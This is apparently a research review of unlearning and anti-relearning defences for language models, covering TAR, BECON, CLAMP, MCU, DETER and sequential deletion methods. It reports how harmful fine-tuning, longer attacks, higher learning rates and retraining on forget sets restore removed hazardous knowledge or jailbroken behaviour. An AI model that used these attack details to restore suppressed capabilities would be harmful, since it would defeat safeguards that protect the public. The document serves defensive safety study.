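Tamirisa and colleagues appear to have trained a separate TAR model for each of the three fields, so their results cover only one concept at a time. Each field had its own forget set, λ_TR was 3 for chemistry and 4 for the others, and the models have names such as TAR-Bio and TAR-Chem. Their chart of TAR's resistance averages over all three fields, which could give the impression that one model had all three safeguards.

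TAR-Bio and TAR-Chem were also tested with harmless fine-tuning on economics texts. Accuracy on school economics questions rose from 59.7 to 64.7 per cent for TAR-Bio and from 58.6 to 62.8 per cent for TAR-Chem. Biosecurity accuracy rose only from 28.1 to 30.1 per cent, and chemical security accuracy fell from 28.4 to 27.5 per cent.

This shows that the models can still learn something harmless without losing their protection. The test compared each model only with itself before fine-tuning, so it doesn't establish whether they learn as well as an ordinary model. Economics is also very different from biology and chemistry. Fine-tuning TAR-Bio on clinical trials would be a harder test, and would matter more to the users the safeguard is likely to inconvenience.

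### BECON's plateau and curvature terms

Nguyen and colleagues designed BECON around their bound on relearning speed, in which a large condition number and small gradients together slow the attacker. Its training objective is

L_align + λ₁L_plateau + λ₂ minₖ‖gₖ‖² − λ₃ maxₖ‖gₖ‖².

L_align trains the model to refuse harmful requests. For the plateau term, BECON takes one small step of length ρ in the direction an attacker would take and measures how far the harmful loss falls. The fall is about ρ times the size of the gradient, so it is about 0.02 when ρ = 0.01 and the gradient has size 2. Training reduces this fall and gives most weight to the examples whose loss changes most.

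The other two terms are a proxy for the condition number of the Hessian, which for a model with 7 billion weights would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, too many to compute. BECON instead splits a batch of harmful examples into small groups, computes the gradient gₖ of each, and trains the model to widen the gap between the largest and smallest ‖gₖ‖². Up to a constant factor, the largest ‖gₖ‖² is a lower bound on the largest singular value of an approximate Hessian, and the smallest is an upper bound on its smallest non-zero singular value.

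These terms conflict with the plateau term, which favors small gradients, but they can be compatible with it if the groups' gradients cancel out. Suppose three groups have gradients of 3, −2.9 and −0.1 along a single weight. Their average is zero, so the loss looks flat for the whole batch, even though the squared gradients range from 0.01 to 9. But the loss could be steep for an attacker whose data resembled only the first group.

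Most of BECON's protection came from its plateau term. Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 1,000 examples, of which 80 per cent were mathematics problems and 20 per cent harmful answers. Without BECON, 23.9 per cent of the model's responses to malicious prompts were harmful. The curvature terms alone reduced this to 20.1 per cent, the plateau term alone to 10.4 per cent, and the two together to 3.7 per cent.

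### BECON's three applications

That experiment simulates a fine-tuning service whose customer slips harmful examples into an ordinary dataset. Nguyen and colleagues ran it with three models and three harmless tasks. BECON had the lowest share of harmful responses in eight of the nine combinations and the second lowest in the ninth. Its accuracy on the harmless task was always the best or second best among the defences.

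For open weights, they let an attacker train Llama-2-7B on harmful data alone. The figures are percentages of harmful responses.

| Passes over the harmful data | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepNoise | 13.0 | 16.3 | 15.7 | 43.4 | 55.8 |
| BECON | 1.0 | 3.4 | 27.5 | 50.2 | 52.5 |

BECON resists short attacks much better than RepNoise, but it does worse at 20 and 50 passes and is about as weak at 100. Higher learning rates also weaken it. Raising the rate from 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ increased BECON's harmful responses from 1.0 to 34.3 per cent, and at 10⁻⁴ they reached 47.9 per cent. BECON therefore offers little protection against the stronger attacks, although Nguyen and colleagues write that it continues to resist many of them. Their other description, that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning without preventing it, fits the results better.

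The immunised model kept most of its general ability. Its MMLU score fell from 45.7 to 45.1 per cent, although its score on ARC, a set of school science questions, fell from 76.3 to 71.7. After harmless fine-tuning, it did better than the ordinary model at classifying news and worse at mathematics.

In the remaining application, Nguyen and colleagues unlearned biosecurity from Zephyr-7B by adding BECON's terms to NPO (negative preference optimisation), which trains a model to treat text from the forget set as a bad answer. Before relearning, the models trained with plain NPO and with BECON both scored about 26 per cent on the biosecurity questions. Three passes of relearning raised accuracy to 51 per cent with plain NPO but left it at 26 per cent with BECON. When the attacker used 60 forget-set samples, accuracy reached 63 per cent with plain NPO and 36 per cent with BECON. This is a clear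 improvement, but it was tested in only one field and against a fairly small attack.

### CLAMP and long attacks

CLAMP is aimed at attackers who keep training for thousands of steps. According to Li and colleagues, it reshapes fine-tuning so that long training towards the harmful task stays contractive. An update rule is contractive if it brings any two starting points closer together, so repeated updates settle at one fixed point.

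Suppose w measures the attacker's progress, starting at 0, and the attacker succeeds at w = 1. If every training step adds 0.01 to w, the attacker succeeds after 100 steps. If every step instead replaces w with 0.9w + 0.01, the first step still raises w to 0.01, but w never exceeds 0.1.

Contractive updates protect a model only if they settle at a fixed point where the harmful loss is still high. Ordinary gradient descent on a bowl-shaped loss is also contractive, but it settles at the bottom of the bowl. Updates that are too large overshoot the fixed point and may never settle, so an attacker could in principle escape by raising the learning rate.

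The same procedure works on image generators, image classifiers and language models. When Li and colleagues ran CLAMP on an image generator under its original attack settings, the similarity gap ratio for five artists ranged from 18 to 40. These results cover single styles in an image model, so they are weak evidence about hazardous knowledge in a language model.

### Unlearning in the minor components

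Xiao and colleagues investigated why relearning is so fast. They recorded the activations of Llama-3.1-8B on a forget set and used principal component analysis to find the directions in which the activations vary most. A few dominant directions accounted for most of the variation. Unlearning changed the model mainly along these directions, and relearning often reversed more than 90 per cent of that change, but much less of the change along the minor directions.

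Their analysis gives an approximate formula for the share of a change that an attacker reverses in T steps along direction k:

Rₖ ≈ 1 − exp(−aσₖ²T),

where σₖ² is the variance of the activations in that direction and a is a constant. With a = 0.001 and T = 50, the attacker reverses 99 per cent of the change in a direction with variance 100, but only 5 per cent in a direction with variance 1. The same formula gives 99 per cent for the minor direction after 5,000 steps, so on this account the method only buys time. Xiao and colleagues add that gradients along minor directions tend to cancel out across a batch, which may stop the attacker from ever fully recovering them. The analysis treats the model as approximately linear.

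Minor component unlearning (MCU) removes the dominant directions from the activations before computing the unlearning loss. It replaces h with

P(h) = h − Σₖ ⟨h, vₖ⟩vₖ,

where v₀ is the direction of the average activation and the other vₖ are the top principal components. The formula removes these directions completely only if they are all at right angles, so v₀ may need adjusting first.

To separate knowledge left in the model from knowledge in the attacker's data, Xiao and colleagues unlearn the whole forget set, fine-tune the model on 80 per cent of it, and measure accuracy on the other 20 per cent. They choose the split so that the two parts share as little information as possible. If accuracy on that 20 per cent recovers, the model probably still held the knowledge.

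| Method | Cybersecurity, before → after attack | MMLU, cybersecurity model | Biosecurity, before → after attack | MMLU, biosecurity model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 57.6 | 65.1 | 64.0 | 65.1 |
| RMU | 28.7 → 54.6 | 52.8 | 26.7 → 49.8 | 45.5 |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8 → 53.9 | 49.3 | 28.0 → 48.7 | 46.5 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2 → 37.2 | 65.0 | 22.1 → 29.7 | 64.8 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 → 31.6 | 64.7 | 22.8 → 26.4 | 64.5 |

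MLP Breaking trains the outputs of some layers to stop resembling their original values, and CIR removes dominant directions from the gradient before each update. Combining MLP Breaking, CIR and MCU gave the best results, with most of the improvement coming from CIR. In cybersecurity, accuracy after attack was 55.8 per cent with MLP Breaking alone, 37.2 with CIR added, and 31.6 with MCU added as well. Adding MCU to RMU hardly helped.

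Xiao and colleagues emphasise how much accuracy rises during the attack. In cybersecurity, MCU cut this rise from 17.0 points to 5.7, but about half of the reduction comes from the MCU version's higher starting score. The version without MCU started at 20.2, below chance, so part of its later rise may not be recovered knowledge.

A further test supports the explanation. When Xiao and colleagues removed 32 middle-ranked or random directions instead of the top 32, accuracy after attack stayed at about 37 per cent. Removing too few directions can be worse than not using MCU. In biosecurity, accuracy was 36.7 per cent when only two directions were removed, compared with 29.7 per cent without MCU.

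### Filtering and suppression during pretraining

All the methods so far change a model that has already learned the restricted concept. A developer can instead filter the pretraining data so that the model learns less of it. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) cite O'Brien and colleagues' *Deep Ignorance* for evidence that the effects of filtering last much longer than those of unlearning after pretraining. They ask whether actively suppressing the concept during pretraining adds anything to filtering.

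The researchers tested DETER on models with up to 1.03 billion parameters, trained from scratch, using medicine as a harmless substitute for hazardous knowledge. They ranked web documents by medical content with a classifier and removed the highest-ranked 20 per cent of the corpus. The most medical of the removed documents, equal to 5 per cent of the corpus, became the forget set. After every 50 ordinary training steps, DETER takes one step of gradient ascent on the forget set, which lowers the probability the model assigns to medical text.

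The ordinary and ascent steps share the weights but keep separate optimiser records, such as running averages of past gradients. In the smallest model, sharing these records increased the damage to loss on biology text from 0.57 to 25.6 without improving resistance.

The attacker fine-tunes each model on PubMed, a collection of medical papers, until its loss on other PubMed text matches that of a model trained on unfiltered data. The table shows how many million tokens this took.

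| Model size | Filtering | Filtering by token | Filtering, then RMU | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, relearning took 20 times as many tokens after DETER as after filtering whole documents, and about nine times as many as after filtering individual medical tokens. Loss on general text was only 0.01 above the unfiltered model's. The damage to biology was somewhat greater than with document filtering and less than with token filtering. DETER's advantage grew with model size, but Glarou and Jaggi used gentler suppression and stricter token filtering at the largest size, so the last row is not strictly comparable with the others.

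The attack still needs little data in absolute terms. Two million tokens is roughly a million and a half words, or a few hundred scientific papers. Some of the early fall in loss may come from learning how medical papers are written, which would make the filtered models look less resistant to relearning than they are. On medical exam questions, DETER stayed ahead of document filtering throughout a longer attack, but token filtering had caught up with DETER by the end.

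Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to a model they had already filtered, so the RMU column can't show whether filtering works better than unlearning. It does show that RMU adds little resistance to relearning in a filtered model, compared with suppression throughout pretraining.

### From one field to several

The table compares the main tests on language models.

| Method | Concept protected in each model | Parameters | Fine-tuning attack | Cost to general ability |
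|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | One field | 8 billion | Mostly 500 steps, or training on 80% of the forget set | About 1 point in Tamirisa and colleagues' tests; 8 to 20 in Xiao and colleagues' |
| RepNoise | Harmful requests in general | 7 billion | 5 to 100 passes | Conversation score of 6.2, with no matched baseline |
| TAR | One field | 8 billion | Mostly 500 steps, in 24 to 26 variants | 7.5 to 12.6 points on MMLU |
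| BECON | Harmful requests in general | 7 billion | 5 to 100 passes | 0.5 points on MMLU, 4.6 on ARC |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | One field | 8 billion | Training on 80% of the forget set | 0.4 to 1.3 points on MMLU |
| DETER | Medicine | Up to 1.03 billion | Up to 0.08% of the pretraining tokens | 0.01 in loss on general text |

Harmful requests may cover many kinds of harm, but a single score for all of them cannot show whether any one kind is easy to relearn.

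TAR worked in biosecurity, chemistry and cybersecurity with almost the same settings, and MCU improved the best combination in both WMDP fields where Xiao and colleagues tried it. A developer can therefore reasonably expect such a method to carry over to another similar field. However, success in separate fields does not show whether one set of weights can hold all the protections.

One reason for doubt is the loss of general ability, which was 12.6, 11.7 and 7.5 points in TAR's three models. If these losses added up, a model with all three safeguards would lose nearly 32 points and score about 36 per cent on a test where guessing gives 25. The real loss could be much smaller, since some of the damage may be common to all three fields, but measuring it would require training a joint model.

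Safeguards added one at a time can also interfere with each other. If a developer ran TAR for biology and then for chemistry, the chemistry run would change the weights that the biology safeguard depends on, and it would include no simulated biology attacks to reveal the damage. A joint run could draw its attacks from all three fields and from mixtures of them, but keeping 48,000 simulated steps for each field would take 144,000 in total.

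Pretraining methods have a similar problem with data. Removing 20 per cent of the corpus for each of three fields could remove up to 60 per cent in total, although hazardous topics are probably much narrower than medicine. Adding a field later would also mean pretraining the model again.

Fine-tuning TAR-Bio on hazardous chemistry would take little compute and would narrow the uncertainty before anyone trains a joint model. The experiment would measure how fast TAR-Bio learns chemistry compared with ordinary Llama-3-8B, and then check whether its biology knowledge has come back.

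## Experiments on removing several topics together or one after another

Researchers have often tested whether one model can lose several topics, but rarely whether it then resists relearning them. Many of these experiments use sequential unlearning, because requests to delete personal data or copyrighted text reach a company over months or years. A developer who wants to restrict three hazardous fields can choose between joint and sequential unlearning, but a fourth field added later would have to be unlearned sequentially.

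### Gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO

Most of these experiments use gradient ascent or a variation on it. Ordinary training raises p, the probability that the model gives to a text. Gradient ascent lowers p for texts in the forget set by minimising

L_GA = log p.

This loss has no lower limit. Cutting p from 1 to 0.01 lowers it by 4.6, and cutting p from 0.01 to 0.0001 lowers it by another 4.6, so training keeps changing the weights long after the model has stopped producing the text. To limit the damage, developers usually add a retain loss. GA+GD, also called GradDiff, continues ordinary training on the retain set. GA+KL penalises predictions on the retain set that differ from the original model's.

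Negative preference optimisation (NPO) weakens the push as forgetting proceeds. It compares p with p_ref, the probability under a frozen copy of the model from before unlearning:

L_NPO = (2/β) log(1 + (p/p_ref)^β),

where β is a positive constant. The gradient of this loss is the gradient of log p multiplied by

w = 2p^β / (p^β + p_ref^β).

At the start, p equals p_ref, so w is 1 and NPO behaves like gradient ascent. With β = 1, w drops to about 0.02 once p falls to 1% of p_ref.

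SimNPO drops the frozen copy. In its simplest form, it replaces p/p_ref with the average probability per token, p^(1/n) for a text of n tokens. Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, say this removes a bias towards texts that are easy to forget. The change could matter when topics are deleted one after another. If the developer makes a new frozen copy before each request, NPO starts every text at w = 1, even one that an earlier request has partly erased. SimNPO gives less weight to a text if the model already assigns it a low probability.

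### Four topics, jointly and in sequence

*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of joint and sequential removal. It introduces SUITE, a training and test set for removing four topics: the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship.

Each topic has 25 facts. A direct question names the topic and asks for a fact, such as how many seconds after liftoff Challenger broke apart. A reverse question gives the fact and asks for the topic. An indirect question replaces the name with a description such as "the disaster of January 1986". The training data contain no indirect questions. A fact counts as still present in the model if any wording of any question elicits it, so the scores are worst cases. The retain questions range from other facts about the shuttle Challenger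 to distant subjects. Some only share a word with the topic, such as a question about the Challenger Deep in the Pacific.

Peleg and colleagues compared ten methods on the Challenger topic with Llama-3.2-3B. After SimNPO, the model still revealed between 60 and 84 per cent of the facts at every setting they tried, and after RMU it revealed at least 76 per cent. They then ran the five best methods on all four topics. The table gives results after sequential removal, with Llama-3.2-3B first in each cell and Ministral-3-3B second.

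| Method | Facts still known (%) | Retain questions correct (%) | Gibberish answers on the topics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 95 / 88 | 53.2 / 53.1 | 0.4 / 0.2 |
| GradDiff | 38 / 6 | 47.4 / 39.9 | 84.1 / 94.1 |
| NPO | 29 / 36 | 43.3 / 41.4 | 25.3 / 12.8 |
| PDU | 33 / 15 | 51.8 / 42.2 | 79.6 / 58.0 |
| JensUn | 14 / 4 | 50.0 / 47.9 | 77.2 / 73.2 |
| JensUn++ | 3 / 3 | 51.6 / 50.1 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

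PDU treats unlearning as a constrained optimisation problem. JensUn trains the model towards a refusal, using a bounded measure of the distance between predictions. The MMLU score stayed within two points of its original value in every row, so the gibberish could not be detected from that score.

JensUn++, the method that Peleg and colleagues propose, trains the model to answer questions on the forget set with a natural refusal, such as "Unfortunately, I am unable to verify this information." Half of the time, the refusal starts immediately. Otherwise, the model is given the beginning of the true answer and has to switch to the refusal partway through. When trained without these partial answers, the model still revealed 48 per cent of the Challenger facts in response to at least one question, even though its training loss was almost zero.

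JensUn++ also multiplies the forget loss by roughly ‖g_r‖/‖g_f‖, the ratio of the retain gradient to the forget gradient at the model's outputs. If the forget gradient has size 10 and the retain gradient 0.5, the factor is 0.05. This stops the forget loss from dominating early in training, when the model still matches its old behaviour on the retain set.

Peleg and colleagues report the results of joint removal as ranges across three models, the third being Qwen3.5-9B. JensUn++ left 0 to 10 per cent of the facts, compared with 4 to 20 per cent for the next best method. Accuracy on the retain questions changed by −1.8 to +0.6 points, whereas sequential removal lowered it by 1 to 3 points. Joint removal therefore preserved slightly more knowledge and removed slightly less than sequential removal. The difference is small enough that tuning could explain it, since the team chose the settings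 on the Challenger topic alone.

The sequential runs show little sign that removing later topics brings back facts removed earlier. After JensUn++ was run on all four topics, none of the facts from the first three came back, but 12 per cent of the facts about Britney Spears, the last topic, remained. That topic may be harder to remove, or going last may make any topic harder to remove. Distinguishing between these explanations would require runs with the topics in different orders.

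Training data mattered as much as the method. Peleg and colleagues also trained on a narrower set, with only direct questions about Challenger and retain questions about other space missions. With NPO, the model retained 16 per cent of the facts when tested with direct questions, but 96 per cent in the worst case. Training on SUITE cut the worst case to 12 per cent. With RMU, the model retained 4 per cent on direct questions and 100 per cent in the worst case, and SUITE's training data didn't help. A low score on a benchmark with one question format, such as WMDP, may therefore overstate how much knowledge a model has lost.

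### Why one deletion makes the next more damaging

Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) found in *FIT to Forget* that a single deletion with gradient ascent did little harm to Llama-3-8B. When deletion requests came one after another, accuracy on both the forget set and the retain set fell sharply within 25 requests.

Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning*, give two reasons for such declines. The first is that each deletion reduces the model's general ability, and these losses add up. The second, which they call cascading degradation, is that earlier deletions also weaken the model's memory of related topics that the developer has yet to remove. If the developer then unlearns one of those topics at full strength, the training overshoots and damages other knowledge.

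They tested the explanation by removing five parts of TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, one after another with NPO and a retain loss. Before each later part was removed, the model already gave that part's answers a much lower probability than it had at the start. They then compared the sequence with separate deletions that each began from the original model, adjusted so that both caused roughly the same amount of forgetting. Each deletion in the sequence reduced general ability more than the matching separate deletion, and the gap widened as the sequence continued. Because the comparison holds forgetting constant, it is good evidence that the order of deletions matters.

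The effect should be strongest for similar topics. Wuerkaixi and colleagues prove for a simple classifier that gradient ascent on one dataset makes the weights move further during later ascent on a correlated one. Hazardous biology and chemistry probably overlap enough for some of this to happen. In the WMDP experiment, unlearning only biology and cybersecurity lowered Zephyr-7B's chemistry accuracy by about four points. This partial forgetting is welcome, but a developer who removes chemistry afterwards should probably unlearn it less aggressively.

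ALKN, the method Wuerkaixi and colleagues propose, adjusts the force automatically. It unlearns by subtracting task vectors. In the ordinary fine-tuning that produces such a vector, the gradient for a word with probability p contains the factor 1/p. A half-forgotten word with p = 0.01 gets a factor of 100, and one with p = 0.9 gets 1.1, so half-forgotten topics produce large task vectors and large subtractions. ALKN multiplies the loss by a soft label,

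ỹ = σ(s(p₀ − 1)),

where p₀ is the word's probability before fine-tuning, s is a constant and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). With s = 5, the initial factors become 0.7 and 0.4, and the half-forgotten word no longer dominates.

ALKN also learns a mask for each request, so different requests change different weights. It lowers the learning rate for weights that earlier requests changed. Wuerkaixi and colleagues report that the model kept over 95 per cent of its general ability after sufficient unlearning, while some other methods destroyed it.

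### Up to 300 requests

Xu and colleagues tested much longer sequences, with up to 300 deletion requests. They fine-tuned models on 600 texts written by GPT-4o, covering personal information, copyrighted content and harmful content, and then deleted some of these texts from the models. A reference model trained only on the retain set shows how a model would behave if it had never seen the deleted texts.

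Their forgetting score is

max(0, 1 − |F/F_ref − 1|),

where F measures how well the unlearned model reproduces the deleted texts and F_ref is the same measure for the reference model. If F_ref is 0.2, an unlearned model with F = 0.2 scores 1. Models with F = 0 and F = 0.4 both score 0, although one has collapsed and the other has forgotten too little. The retention score applies the same formula to the retain set. The table shows forgetting and retention for Llama-3-8B.

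| Method | 60 requests | 180 requests | 300 requests | MMLU after 300 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 24.4 |
| NPO | 0.25 / 0.28 | 0.15 / 0.13 | 0.12 / 0.09 | 58.4 |
| NPO+KL | 0.66 / 0.68 | 0.64 / 0.65 | 0.59 / 0.60 | 61.2 |
| ALKN | 0.84 / 0.80 | 0.74 / 0.69 | 0.60 / 0.62 | 62.2 |
| FIT | 0.90 / 0.88 | 0.75 / 0.72 | 0.73 / 0.71 | 65.6 |
| Reference model | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 66.0 |

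Gradient ascent had reduced the model's MMLU score to chance level. A larger model also collapsed, but later. With gradient ascent, Qwen3-14B still scored 0.62 and 0.68 on the two measures after 60 requests, but zero on both by 180.

FIT, the method in the fifth row, first filters out passages that repeat earlier requests, because deleting them again would keep suppressing words that many texts share. A similarity check alone would treat "My name is Alice" and "My name is Bob" as repeats, so FIT discards a similar passage only if leaving it out also makes little difference to the loss.

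FIT then chooses an unlearning method based on how sensitive the loss is to the text of the request. When the sensitivity is low, it trains on random labels, which is an aggressive method. It uses NPO when the sensitivity is moderate and NPO+KL when it is high. It updates only the quarter of the layers that most affect the loss on that request.

Varying the method contributed most to the result. When Xu and colleagues stopped varying it, the scores for forgetting and retention after 300 requests fell to 0.14 and 0.07. Updating every layer gave 0.40 and 0.48, and skipping the filter gave 0.66 and 0.63. Even with every part of FIT switched on, both scores dropped by about 0.17 between 60 and 300 requests, so FIT slows the decline but doesn't stop it. A developer removing three fields would make far fewer requests, though each would probably cover thousands of documents.

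### Keeping deletions apart

ALKN tries to give each deletion request its own weights, but the deletions may still interfere with each other. Belieni and colleagues point out that every input passes through the whole network, so changing one set of weights can alter how the others process an earlier topic. Their method, Continual Orthogonal Projection (COP), instead preserves each layer's responses to earlier topics.

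COP was tested on TOFU and on RWKU, a benchmark of knowledge about well-known people. Adding COP's projection to existing unlearning objectives preserved more general ability without weakening forgetting, and prevented the collapse that occurred without it. COP also forgot more effectively than methods designed for successive deletion requests. O³ puts all deletions into a LoRA adapter and uses a detector to decide when to apply it. In these tests, neither O³ nor ALKN maintained both forgetting and general ability as requests accumulated. ALKN therefore did less well in two other groups' experiments than in the paper that introduced it.

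The projection is easy to implement wrongly because the developer has to apply it to the final step, after the optimiser Adam has rescaled the gradient. Suppose an old topic produces the input (1, −1) and the projected gradient is (2, 2). Their dot product is zero, so a step along the gradient leaves the old response unchanged. If Adam then divides the two entries by 1 and 4, the step becomes (2, 0.5) and the dot product becomes 1.5, so the step changes the old response. COP also can't repair an old deletion that has already drifted, because it is only meant to prevent further change.

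Tang and Khanna try to separate the forget set from the retain set inside the model. For each forget text they take a paraphrase, randomly switch off some activations in both versions, and average the activations of each. Let s⁺ be the similarity between the two versions and s⁻ the similarity between the forget text and a retain text. They add a contrastive term,

−2τ log σ((s⁺ − s⁻)/τ),

to an ordinary unlearning loss, where τ sets how sharply the term responds to the difference. Minimising it pulls the versions of a forget text together and pushes them away from the retain set.

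In a sequence of four deletion requests on MUSE-News, a benchmark of news articles, the model's retained knowledge fell by 37.1 per cent with SimNPO alone and by 3.0 per cent when the contrastive term was added. But the term also weakened forgetting over the sequence. The model may have kept some of its knowledge because the deletion was weaker, and only a comparison at equal forgetting, like that of Wuerkaixi and colleagues, could show how much.

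### Whether deleted topics return

Deleting another topic or fine-tuning the model can bring a deleted topic back. SUITE's results on later deletions are encouraging, but the evidence on fine-tuning is much worse.

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2026), which has the same lead author as FIT, removed scientific abstracts and computer code from Yi-6B. A single deletion with GA+KL lowered accuracy on the forget set from 78.9 per cent to between 66.2 and 71.0 per cent, depending on the learning rate. One pass of fine-tuning over the forget set brought accuracy back to about 77 per cent. The other five methods the study compared were often just as easy to reverse.

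Xu and colleagues also ran sequences of up to 100 requests on Yi-6B and, with mathematics problems, on Qwen-2.5-7B. With gradient ascent or random labels at moderate settings, the model lost both the forget set and the retain set, but fine-tuning restored both. At harsher settings the model collapsed permanently. A collapse can therefore look like thorough deletion when the knowledge is still recoverable. Hostile prompts and compression of the weights failed to recover the knowledge from the collapsed models, so a developer who used only those tests would have missed it. In one case the deletion seemed permanent and the rest of the model survived, but they describe this as exceptionally hard to achieve.

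Relearning was fastest when the attacker trained on the forget set itself and slower with the retain set or unrelated text. FIT's relearning tests used only those slower sources, on the grounds that access to the forget set is unrealistic and would defeat the purpose of a privacy request. SUITE's tests used the retain set. These choices suit personal data, but an attacker who wants to restore hazardous biology knowledge can download papers on it. Tang and Khanna report that 32 steps of fine-tuning closed more than half of the gap between a SimNPO model and the model before unlearning. Their contrastive term made recovery harder.

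### From biographies to hazardous fields

The sequences above removed invented authors, celebrities, historical events, news articles, abstracts and code, but no hazardous field. FIT includes a harmful category, but it contains texts such as rumours, which the paper distinguishes from truly unsafe material.

Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, argues that success in removing invented authors may not carry over to hazardous science. An invented author has few connections to anything else the model knows, whereas hazardous and harmless science share vocabulary, methods and much of the model's internal processing. Checking a security patch, for example, takes many of the same skills as exploiting the flaw it fixes.

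Ronchetti's remedy uses the same kind of projection as COP but protects harmless science instead of earlier deletions. In four small models, the main directions for harmless questions took up an average of 8 per cent of the dimensions in the layers that the method changes. Three fields whose directions don't overlap would take up about 24 per cent, not counting any directions reserved for earlier deletions, so lack of space might not be the main obstacle.

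The removal worked better on some models than on others. On Qwen3.5-4B, compliance with harmful requests fell from 22.5 to 3.9 per cent with no loss on matching harmless questions, but on Gemma-3-4B it fell only from 30.6 to 23.3 per cent. A version that edits the weights without training lowered accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 41.1 to 39.1 per cent on Gemma and from 38.4 to 31.5 per cent on Granite. These early results, from a single-author preprint, suggest that sparing harmless science can leave much hazardous knowledge in place.

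### A mechanism shared across harm types

If a model used the same weights for every kind of harmful answer, a developer could address several kinds with one change. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, found that different kinds of harmful answers partly rely on the same weights.

They collected harmful answers from jailbroken models, meaning models whose safeguards they had bypassed, and gave each weight W the score

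W × ∂L/∂W,

where L is the loss on those answers. The score estimates how the loss would change if they set the weight to zero. For example, a weight of 2 with a gradient of −0.5 scores −1, so removing it would raise the loss by about 1 and make the harmful answer less likely. They picked the weights with the most negative scores, spared any that mattered for ordinary instructions, and set the rest to zero. This removed between 0.0005 and 0.001 per cent of the model's weights, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion.

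The pruned models produced far fewer harmful answers under several kinds of jailbreak, while most general abilities changed little. The ability to follow instructions declined most, partly because the models refused too often, even when asked harmless questions about personal finance. When Orgad and colleagues also disabled refusal, the models often responded to harmful requests with incoherent text. The harmful weights were much easier to separate from useful ones in models that had gone through safety training than in models that had only been pretrained.

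Researchers tested whether different types of harm depend on the same weights by choosing weights to prune using one type and measuring the effect on another. They left out prompts that belonged to both types, such as requests for malware that steals personal data when testing how pruning for malware affects privacy violations. Pruning for malware substantially reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm, and in nearly every other pairing, pruning for one type also reduced the other. The weights chosen for malware overlapped considerably with those for physical harm, but the weights for harmful content had almost no overlap with those for general trivia.

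This interference helps the developer, but it concerns producing harmful answers rather than knowing a hazardous field. The pruned models could still recognise a harmful request and explain its risks. When Orgad and colleagues tried to isolate factual knowledge with the same method, they couldn't separate it from the model's other abilities. A model can answer WMDP's questions without complying with any harmful request. Pruning the shared mechanism might therefore make a model less willing or able to write out a dangerous protocol while leaving its knowledge of virology intact.

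Fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restored the ability to produce harmful answers. The overlap between harm types may therefore help an attacker, since relearning one could bring back the others. A direct test would be to fine-tune a pruned model on malware alone, then measure how much hate speech and how many instructions for physical harm it produces.

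## Experiments on combining unlearning with other changes to a model

After protecting a model, a developer may still correct outdated facts in it, compress it to run on cheaper hardware, or add another defence. These changes often alter the same weights, so they can accidentally weaken the protection. Many evaluations would miss the damage. *One Risk Down, Another Up* (2025) points out that they typically measure each risk by itself or weigh a risk against the model's usefulness.

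### Measuring whether two changes can coexist

Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024), in *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, tested 417 combinations of changes, mainly on Llama-3-8B, with further tests on models that included Mistral-7B and Yi-1.5-9B. The changes were of three kinds:

- Unlearning, with gradient ascent, GradDiff or RMU.
- Knowledge editing, which teaches a model new answers to particular questions. The methods were ordinary fine-tuning, LoRA and MEMIT, which adjusts a few layers to change many facts at once.
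- Compression. Wanda and SparseGPT prune the model by setting some weights to zero, while GPTQ and AWQ quantise it, which means storing each weight with fewer bits.

They applied each pair of changes in both orders. Let s₁ and s₂ be the scores for one of the two aims, such as successful editing, in the two orders, with 1 as complete success. Then

order-free error = 1 − max(s₁, s₂),

order sensitivity = |s₁ − s₂|.

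The first measure is the error that remains in the better order, and the second is how much the order matters. Lower is better for both. The printed formula for order-free error takes the smaller score, but the results use the larger one. When the experimenter varies a setting such as the amount of pruning, each order produces a curve, and the measures become the area above the better curve and the area between the two curves.

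For example, edit success was 0.946 when Wanda pruned 25 per cent of a model's weights before MEMIT edited it, and 0.701 when MEMIT edited it first. The order-free error is therefore 0.05 and the order sensitivity 0.24. MMLU scores barely differed between the two orders, so a developer who checked only general ability would not have noticed the lost edits. The size of this gap may be specific to one setting, since pruning 35 per cent of the weights after editing left edit success at 0.85, and order sensitivity was close to zero on Mistral and Yi.

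Successful unlearning means low accuracy on WMDP, so the order-free error is the lower of the accuracies from the two orders. Its practical floor is 0.25, the accuracy expected from guessing. Low order sensitivity doesn't by itself mean that unlearning worked. Gradient ascent combined with editing by fine-tuning had an order sensitivity of 0.00 on WMDP because it failed equally in both orders, leaving accuracy at 0.47.

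### Unlearning and editing

In the editing experiments, Kolbeinsson and colleagues taught the model 50 general-knowledge facts per batch and averaged the results over ten batches. Each cell below gives results for fine-tuning, MEMIT and LoRA, in that order.

| Unlearning method | Edit error | Edit order sensitivity | WMDP error | WMDP order sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.93 / 0.52 / 0.00 | 0.07 / 0.48 / 1.00 | 0.47 / 0.40 / 0.28 | 0.00 / 0.05 / 0.07 |
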